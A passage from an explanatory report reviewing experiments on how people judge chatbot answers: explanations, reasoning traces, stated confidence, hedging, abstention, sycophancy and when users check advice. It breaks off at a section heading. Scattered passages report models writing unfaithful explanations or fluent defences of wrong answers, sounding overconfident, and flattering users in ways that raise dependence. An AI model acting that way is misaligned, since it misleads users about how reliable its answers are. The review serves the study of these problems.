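Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than people would tolerate in a chatbot they used every day. If a chatbot were right 90 percent of the time, and participants accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they accepted Theta's, they would get 63 percent of questions right with the answer alone, 69 percent with sources, 72 percent with an explanation and 74 percent with both. Sources alone would give better results than sources with an explanation only if the chatbot were right less than about 57 percent of the time.

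The experiment therefore gives little reason to remove explanations from a good chatbot. But people would score 90 percent by accepting everything such a chatbot says, and the explanations raise scores mainly by making people accept more of its answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Believing one wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together could do more harm than ignoring several right ones.

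### Experiments in which explanations improved judgment

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on LSAT questions. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it 62.5 percent of the time when it was right, and reached the right answer 27.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation written by an LLM, these figures were 89.2 and 47.5 percent, and with one written by experts, they were 68.3 and 36.2 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 percent with the prediction alone to 72.5 percent with the LLM's explanation. These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 percent of the questions, so people who saw the LLM's explanations did better than they would have by always following the AI.

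Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no overall benefit. Their explanations were at most two sentences long and gave reasons only for the choice the machine recommended. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to judge an argument about it, so a more complete explanation may make a bad step easier to find. This would fit the theory about the effort of checking, but the two results could differ for other reasons.

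A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gave people evidence as well as explanations. Adding explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied more on the system used its explanations more, while those who said they relied less used the evidence more.

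### Exam problems too hard to check

An explanation may matter most to people who can't work out the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, an LLM that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, judged whether each was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

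The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw the following:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, gave reasons why it was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong

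They also calculated a false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 percent of right answers and 54.2 percent of wrong ones. Since half the answers were wrong, their false trust rate was 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3 percent.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | False trust rate |
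|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54 to 58 percent, but the false trust rate still fell because acceptance of right answers rose by much more.

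#### What the results support

Some of Palod and colleagues' conclusions do not match these figures. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer alone produced the highest false trust rate. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. In their abstract, they also describe traces as persuasive but uninformative, and the two-sided explanation as the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

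In the table, however, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. The statistical analysis in the appendix also showed no measurable difference in accuracy between those two formats. Even the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

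The experiment was also small. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so most of the acceptance rates are uncertain by nearly 10 points either way. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, the two-sided explanation reliably improved judgment in two comparisons. People who saw it judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation. In a simpler comparison of the percentages, either difference could be due to chance. The appendix does not compare the trace directly with the answer alone, but the trace group's accuracy suggests a benefit of about the same size.

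The one-sided explanation therefore looks like the riskiest format, while the trace may have helped, possibly because a trace can contain signs that the reasoning is wrong. In the paper's example, R1's trace includes a doubt about whether a rule it has just used is always valid. DeepSeek V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, which did not call for such doubts. The researchers did not test this possibility, and the formats also differed in length, which may affect how convincing they were.

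#### Feeling that one understands

After each problem, participants who had seen more than the AI's answer said whether the extra material had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations and 57 percent of the traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not have shown how R1 reached its answers.

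People accepted R1's answer 87 percent of the time when they found its trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they did not. Calculated from the paper's figures, R1's accuracy was about 55 percent when people found the trace helpful and 44 percent when they did not. People therefore treated a helpful trace as strong evidence that the answer was right, although it was only weak evidence.

The effect of explanations also seems to have depended on how much participants knew. Those who said they could not solve a problem judged 47 percent of answers correctly when shown the answer alone, 51 percent with a one-sided explanation, 57 percent with a two-sided one and 59 percent with a trace. Those who said they knew the solution immediately did best with the answer alone, at 80 percent, perhaps because they could compare it with their own. Few people said this, so the result for this group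 is only suggestive.

### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives people reasons for doubt that they might not have found themselves. Bansal and colleagues tested early versions. In one, the machine highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict as well as words that supported its own. In another, it did this only when its confidence was low. The second version made people agree with the machine less often when its confidence was low, but it did not make them measurably more accurate. Someone who begins to doubt a recommendation still has to find the right answer. Participants in the exam experiment only had to say whether the AI's answer was correct, which is easier and may be why the two-sided format looks better there.

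The two-sided format also produces objections to correct answers. In the paper's example, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly. The reasons against its answer were mostly mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, but nothing suggested that R1 had made them. Participants accepted 68 percent of correct answers with the two-sided explanation, compared with 74 percent with the one-sided one. If these acceptance rates held elsewhere, the one-sided explanation would lead to more correct judgments whenever the AI was right more than about 64 percent of the time.

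Objections may be more useful for personal decisions. If the chatbot tells the couple that a five-year deal could be expensive to leave when they move, they learn something relevant to their plans, and the warning is still true even if five years is the better choice. None of these experiments tested advice of that kind.

### Whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. A fluent explanation can be unfaithful because LLMs generate text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. When a chatbot answers before explaining, the explanation depends on the answer already given, and the model can write a plausible defence of that answer even if it is wrong.

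Kim and colleagues created their materials by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer to a question was correct. The resulting explanations were similar to those ChatGPT gave when simply asked the question, and participants rated them about as highly as explanations of right answers.

A reasoning trace can influence the answer that follows it without accurately describing how the model reached that answer. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which a correct trace was only loosely associated with a correct answer, and others in which models did not always reach their answers the way their traces described. Users of commercial chatbots often see only a summary of the trace, which may leave out more of the process.

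Many users assume that explanations are faithful. Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its replies at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. Three people who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected this. One said developers had trained ChatGPT to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

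An unfaithful explanation can still help, because an argument can be sound regardless of what produced it. If a chatbot recommends one of two mortgages and adds up the fees and monthly payments for each, a couple choosing between them can check the figures against the lenders' offers and redo the sums without knowing what led the model to its recommendation. This works only if they can follow the steps and if a wrong recommendation would leave a visible error in those steps.

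Faithfulness matters more when the couple wants to know what influenced the recommendation, such as whether the chatbot took account of their plan to move in three years. Its explanation could mention the move even if the plan didn't affect the recommendation. They could ask again without mentioning the move and see whether the recommendation changes, but they would need to do this several times, because LLMs sometimes give different answers to exactly the same question.

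## How stated confidence, length and tone change belief in an answer

A couple who can't check a chatbot's reasons for recommending a five-year mortgage can still notice how confident it sounds. Most people would expect "You should fix for five years" to be right more often than "five years might suit you". That is a sensible expectation with human advisers. A mechanic who admits she isn't sure about the gearbox is probably wrong more often than one who has no doubts, and mechanics who bluff risk losing customers. With a chatbot, the expectation helps only if the chatbot sounds more confident when its answer is more likely to be right.

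In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 expressions of uncertainty. The researchers attached the expressions to statements that nobody could verify, so that participants' own knowledge would not affect the numbers. On average, participants gave higher probabilities to expressions that conveyed more confidence.

The phrases also affect whether people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent when it began "I am certain it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" led to more reliance than "I'm pretty sure it's", at 68 percent. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about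 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The task also didn't use real LLM replies, in which the text after the opening phrase also affects readers.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by how much confidence people had in them, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

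ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a borrower rates 100 of a chatbot's answers about mortgages, using only three levels of confidence.

| Borrower's confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

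The ECE is 0.15, so the borrower's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. This borrower was overconfident about the first 80 answers and underconfident about the last 20. Average confidence was 74 percent and accuracy was 63 percent, so the borrower was overconfident by 11 points overall.

Researchers measure discrimination, which ECE doesn't capture, with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The borrower's AUC is 0.59 if ties count as half, not much better than guessing.

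### What the model's probabilities show and readers miss

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures to compare LLMs' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The two main experiments had 301 US participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

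An LLM calculates a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers scaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 1 and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

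Participants didn't see these numbers, which chatbots don't normally display. For each of 40 questions, they read the question and the LLM's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The "default" columns below are for explanations that the LLMs wrote without instructions about confidence. The "matched" columns are for explanations whose wording fitted the model's confidence.

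| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people, default | ECE, people, matched | AUC, model | AUC, people, default | AUC, people, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model's figure and people's figure the calibration gap (for ECE) or the discrimination gap (for AUC). With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The models' probabilities therefore contained much information about which answers were wrong, but the default explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

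The researchers conclude that people overestimate how accurate LLMs are. Part of this overestimate may come from how the researchers chose their questions. They spread them across all levels of model confidence, which over-represented hard questions. GPT-4o mini answered 63 percent of the chosen questions correctly, compared with 85 percent of the full set of 5,000. Someone who expected it to be right 80 percent of the time would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment but slightly underestimated it on the full set. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because AUC, which measures that ability, doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong.

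#### Longer answers

In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the LLMs to write answers of three lengths, saying they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, about 9 words, gave the answer and the level of confidence but no reasons.

People's confidence in an answer rose with the certainty of its wording and with its length. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* similarly argues that people are primed to trust fluent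 language and so mistake plausible text for knowledge.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. Carts that are stuck together must move in the same direction, so the model gave a false reason to doubt a correct answer.

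#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. No participant used such a chatbot. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, "somewhat sure" explanations when it was between 65 and 75 percent, and "sure" explanations when it was above 75 percent.

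For GPT-3.5, matching removed about 70 percent of the calibration gap and 65 percent of the discrimination gap. For PaLM2, it removed about half of the calibration gap and a third of the discrimination gap. With GPT-4o mini, people became better calibrated than the model, and the discrimination gap halved.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUC 0.649, a reduction of a little over a third in each gap. In another experiment with 81 people, the LLMs rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, and matching again improved both measures.

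Matched wording helped participants judge the LLM's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the LLM 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the LLM was right on 39 percent of those questions. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, too, doubting an answer did not help people find a better one.

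### How well LLMs can tell when they are right

Honest wording also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 LLMs to answer six sets of questions and state the probability that each answer was right. On average the models gave 88 percent, and they were right 79 percent of the time.

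Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it is also common in people, but the average does not show it. On logic problems from the LSAT, anyone who chose between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 by stated confidence would have picked the much less accurate model. GPT-4o gave an average confidence of 86 percent and was right 36 percent of the time, while o3 gave 82 percent and was right 97 percent of the time.

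Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the kind of question by asking models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex, who had already reached a given age, would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables. On average, the models gave a 34 percent chance of being within one year, when the real chance was 10 percent, and an 81 percent chance of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92 percent.

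Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models. Some may have memorized the life tables from their training data, since more than 70 percent of replies from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong signs of this. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.04 and its replies contained hardly any such signs.

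Not all reasoning models were well calibrated, though. In another test, the researchers gave the models ready-made answers, about half of them wrong, told the models that the answers were their own, and asked how likely each was to be right. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates averaged 96 percent, while o3's averaged 54 percent.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models answer more questions correctly, but if the hard-easy effect persists, they will still be overconfident on questions that are hard for them. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which people, like the four LLMs tested, tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia, at predicting football games and Oscar winners, and at a drawing-recognition game.

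A confidence rating that a model gives on request also isn't the same as the tone of its ordinary replies. Steyvers and Michael suspect that training contributes to a confident tone. Developers adjust LLMs using people's ratings of the models' replies, so if raters prefer confident answers, the models will learn to produce them whether or not the confidence is justified.

### Does hedging improve judgment?

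When a chatbot hedges, people might get better at spotting its mistakes, or they might accept fewer of its answers, right or wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges on 404 people, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most could read answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, half of the answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

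People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers than people who saw no hedges, agreed with those answers less often, and got more questions right. General hedges had similar but weaker effects, none of them statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than general ones.

Accuracy rose even though the hedges were random and so carried no information about which answers were wrong. When half the answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, becoming equally wary of all of them leaves accuracy unchanged. People rejected more of the wrong answers, but their rejections of right answers must have risen less. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues likewise attributes the gain to less overreliance on wrong answers. Doubt probably made people think further or check other sources, which they were free to do. The participants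 who judged GPT-4o mini's trivia answers, by contrast, were told not to look anything up.

This benefit could disappear with a more reliable chatbot. Suppose random hedges cut acceptance of right answers from 80 to 70 percent and of wrong answers from 80 to 60 percent. If the chatbot is right half the time, people's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises from 50 to 55 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy falls from 74 to 67 percent, because the hedges lead them to reject many more right answers than wrong ones.

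Hedges are more useful when a chatbot hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose the 90 percent chatbot hedges 20 of its 100 answers, including 7 of its 10 mistakes. (Those hedges would have an AUC of 0.78, the same as GPT-4o mini's confidence.) Someone who checks only the hedged answers will find 7 mistakes, compared with about 2 if the chatbot had hedged 20 answers at random. But the other 13 hedged answers are right, so someone who chose the opposite of every hedged answer would get 84 right, fewer than the 90 they would get by accepting everything. Even well-placed hedges therefore help only people who respond by checking.

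Showing uncertainty in more detail may also make people more comfortable with an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four conditions that differed in how finely they broke uncertainty down. People's confidence in the LLM's answers did not differ measurably between conditions, averaging 3.4 to 3.6 out of 5. But people who saw uncertainty for individual tokens, the small pieces of text an LLM generates, agreed with the LLM more often. They were also more confident in their own final answers than people who saw one of the coarser displays.

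### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

A chatbot can withhold a doubtful answer instead of hedging it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether this changes how people respond to the advice they do get. They analysed data from 455 people who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, retirement and debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their mind.

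One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would help. For this group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, but the researchers had chosen those two at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to the AI's recommendation.

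The effect of the AI sometimes declining to advise depended on how highly people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 53 percent switched if the AI had sometimes declined, against 38 percent if it never had. Among the rest, 68 percent switched if it had sometimes declined and 73 percent if it never had, a difference that could be due to chance. How often people's first choices were good did not predict how they responded.

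The self-rated experts were no more confident in the selective AI's recommendations, but they seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice took it 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later, while acceptance among those with the selective AI rose from 61 to 67 percent. Those with the selective AI also found the tasks less mentally demanding, although the statistical analysis attributes only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance to this.

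The AI's recommendations were always good, so accepting more of them could only help, and self-rated experts did choose better with the selective AI. Without any bad advice, the experiment can't show whether declining to answer makes people better at telling good advice from bad. In a real product, the main benefit of declining should come from withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, which declining at random doesn't do. Self-rated experts could also become more willing to accept the mistakes that remain.

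### Speed

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2026) had participants watch humans or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each seemed. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants attributed more confidence to those that answered quickly or seemed to find the decision easy, even when this was unjustified. The article's subtitle presents this as people overestimating AI's accuracy, but participants were rating confidence, and someone can think an adviser is very confident and still doubt its answer.

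A person who hesitates may well be unsure, but a chatbot's delay can have other causes, such as a busy server. Reasoning models are slower because they work through the problem before answering, and they were the better calibrated group in Michael's life-expectancy test. A user who interprets the delay as doubt could therefore trust the less reliable model more.

### Agreement and flattery

Users may also trust a chatbot because it agrees with them, but agreement is weak evidence of reliability, even when the user is usually right. Suppose a user answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes mistakes independently of the chatbot. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time will agree with the user on 74 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one that is right 70 percent of the time will agree on 62 percent. Each agreement therefore favours the more accurate chatbot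 by only about 1.2 to 1.

If a user is right 80 percent of the time, a chatbot that always agrees with them would also be right 80 percent of the time, so its advice would add nothing. But it would agree with the user more often than an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time, so anyone who judged advisers by agreement would prefer the chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied flattery experimentally, which Jones and colleagues had not done. In a live study about conflicts with other people, they compared a sycophantic AI, which sided with the user, with a non-sycophantic one. People who used the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict.

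Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to return to it. Sycophancy raised trust in the AI's performance by 0.30, trust in its morals by 0.31 and willingness to return by 0.51. All three effects were statistically reliable. By comparison, one extra point on a scale of favourable attitudes to AI was associated with an increase of 0.37 in trust in the AI's performance and 0.43 in willingness to return.

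Participants weren't answering questions with known answers, so their higher trust doesn't directly show that they became worse at recognising bad advice. Some of them may have been in the right. But the researchers varied how far the AI took the user's side, not its knowledge, so the extra trust in its performance is unlikely to reflect a real improvement. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality. If developers train chatbots on ratings like these, the chatbots will learn to agree with users more often.

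## When people check advice and when they do not

A couple who can't judge a chatbot's mortgage advice from its reasons or tone can still check it by calling a broker or reading the lender's terms. Checking takes time, and nobody checks every answer. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort the check takes.

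### The cost of checking

In its simplest form, the rule is to check when

chance that the advice is wrong × loss avoided by catching the mistake > cost of checking

Checking advice is worthwhile when the check costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. In an example with invented figures, a chatbot recommends a restaurant and says it is open on Mondays. The diner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will be closed and would pay $20 to avoid a wasted trip, so the expected loss is $2. Looking up the opening hours takes a minute, which costs about 33 cents if the diner values time at $20 an hour, so the diner should check them. Reading reviews to find out whether the food is good might take half an hour, which costs $10. If there is a 20 percent chance of a $15 disappointment, the expected loss is only $3, so the diner should skip the reviews.

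The same person takes a blood thinner and asks whether a common painkiller is safe with it. The chatbot answers yes, and its answers to such questions are wrong 1 percent of the time. If a wrong "yes" would do $20,000 of harm on average, the expected loss is $200, while a ten-minute call to a pharmacist costs $3.33. The call is worthwhile if more than 1 in 6,000 such answers is wrong. If the chatbot wrongly answers no, the person only has a headache for an evening. If that headache is valued at $20, the expected loss is 20 cents, and the person can reasonably skip the call.

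So a more reliable answer can need checking more than a less reliable one. The rule also assumes that a check would reveal the mistake. If a check would catch it only half the time, the expected benefit halves, and a check that repeats the original mistake has no benefit, however little effort it takes.

People have to guess how likely the advice is to be wrong, and their guess depends on how much they trust the adviser. Someone who thinks a chatbot is almost never wrong will find few checks worthwhile, even if they perfectly weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do.

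### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose AI as a third system that can assist or replace the other two. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from using an AI to aid one's own reasoning, as one might use a calculator.

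Three experiments used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

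In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, and those who had the chatbot opened it on a little over half the questions. The table shows the results of this experiment and the third, in which some of the 450 participants received money and feedback. The accuracy figures include questions on which people did not open the chat, but the last two columns cover only those on which they did.

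| Group | Accuracy without chatbot | Accuracy, chatbot right | Accuracy, chatbot wrong | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the chatbot's, and its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction if we assume that the chatbot affected only those who opened it. For every 100 wrong answers it gave them, they would have been right about 47 times on their own and were right about 20 times with it, a loss of about 27 right answers. In the other 53 or so cases in which they followed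 it, they would have been wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer from the AI as surrender, which gives a rate of 73.2 percent across the three experiments. They did not observe how much anyone thought, so this rate would include anyone who worked through the problem and made the same mistake. It would also miss anyone who copied a right answer without reading the question.

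Surrender can also be sensible, as the paper acknowledges. At the rates in the first experiment, having the chatbot improves accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36 percent of the time. But although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it were more confident in their own answers (77 percent on average, against 65 percent for those working alone) and so had less reason to check.

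Wharton Executive Education (2026), the business school's training arm, reports the researchers' claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Results from seven puzzles, each presented with a chatbot beside it, cannot establish that claim.

#### Less time, more money

The second experiment, with 485 people, made thinking harder by giving some of them only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People with the limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than people with no limit (49.9 percent of the time, against 53.9 percent), even though they had less time to think. The limit did not measurably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it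 was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants, and accepted right advice slightly more often. They were also better at telling the two apart, as their acceptance rate was 35 points higher for right advice than for wrong advice, compared with 8 points for the others.

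Feedback had not improved discrimination in Jones and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that people can solve Shaw and Nave's puzzles by thinking harder, whereas thinking may not reveal whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball. Under the checking rule, the money raised the loss from a mistake, and the feedback probably raised people's estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave tested the money and feedback only together, so their separate effects are unknown.

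Even these participants were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong (45.5 percent) than on the question they answered without it (64.2 percent). Their overall accuracy with the chatbot was 63.3 percent, so advice that was wrong half the time did not improve accuracy even among people who were trying hard.

Across the three experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so.

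### Checking with a web search at hand

People at home can look up an answer as well as think about it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people; the chatbot's right answer was a tigress and its wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

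Most participants checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only in certain circumstances, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked selectively with other AI tools, but many were probably less selective than they believed.

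Trust was the strongest predictor of who checked the chatbot's answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions. People also opened websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. But whether an answer was correct had no measurable effect on whether people checked it.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless. Every question in the experiment was worth the same small reward. If a person can't tell which answers are doubtful, the checking rule gives the same result for all six, so it makes sense to check either all of them or none. That choice will depend on how much the person trusts chatbots and how much they mind the effort. The experiment can't show whether the same people would check advice about a drug interaction more carefully than a restaurant recommendation.

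Checking the advice could also have changed how much people trusted it. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants brought to the experiment, but measured it afterwards. A participant who looked everything up and found three mistakes by the chatbot may have reported low trust as a result.

#### Which checks went with accuracy

People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because the researchers looked for topics on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who searched the web could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. A web search might work much better for checking a restaurant's opening hours.

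Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying a chatbot's answers with other AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, but their analysis only weakly supports this. People who generally used more of these tools were more accurate than people who used fewer, but a given person did no better on questions for which they used more of them than usual. The people who used more tools may simply have been better at research. By contrast, people did slightly better on questions for which they sent the original chatbot more messages than usual. That chatbot could search the web and, unlike the advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, had no instructions to defend its mistakes.

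#### A friendly chatbot

Half the experiment concerned the chatbot's manner. Some participants got a neutral version and others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Both versions gave the same answers and sources.

Warmth did not affect whether people checked. When the chatbot was wrong, however, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version. The effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (a coefficient of 0.66, compared with 0.72 when it was wrong), so warmth more likely makes people somewhat more accepting in general, if it has an effect at all. The paper instead presents the result as a particular danger of warmth, because only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, though it only just passed the usual threshold. Warmth also did not measurably reduce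 accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With four options, people who rejected its answer could still pick another wrong one.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because most people who began the survey left after reading about the browser extension. Those who stayed may have been more comfortable with technology, or less protective of their privacy, than people in general.

### When a second AI agrees

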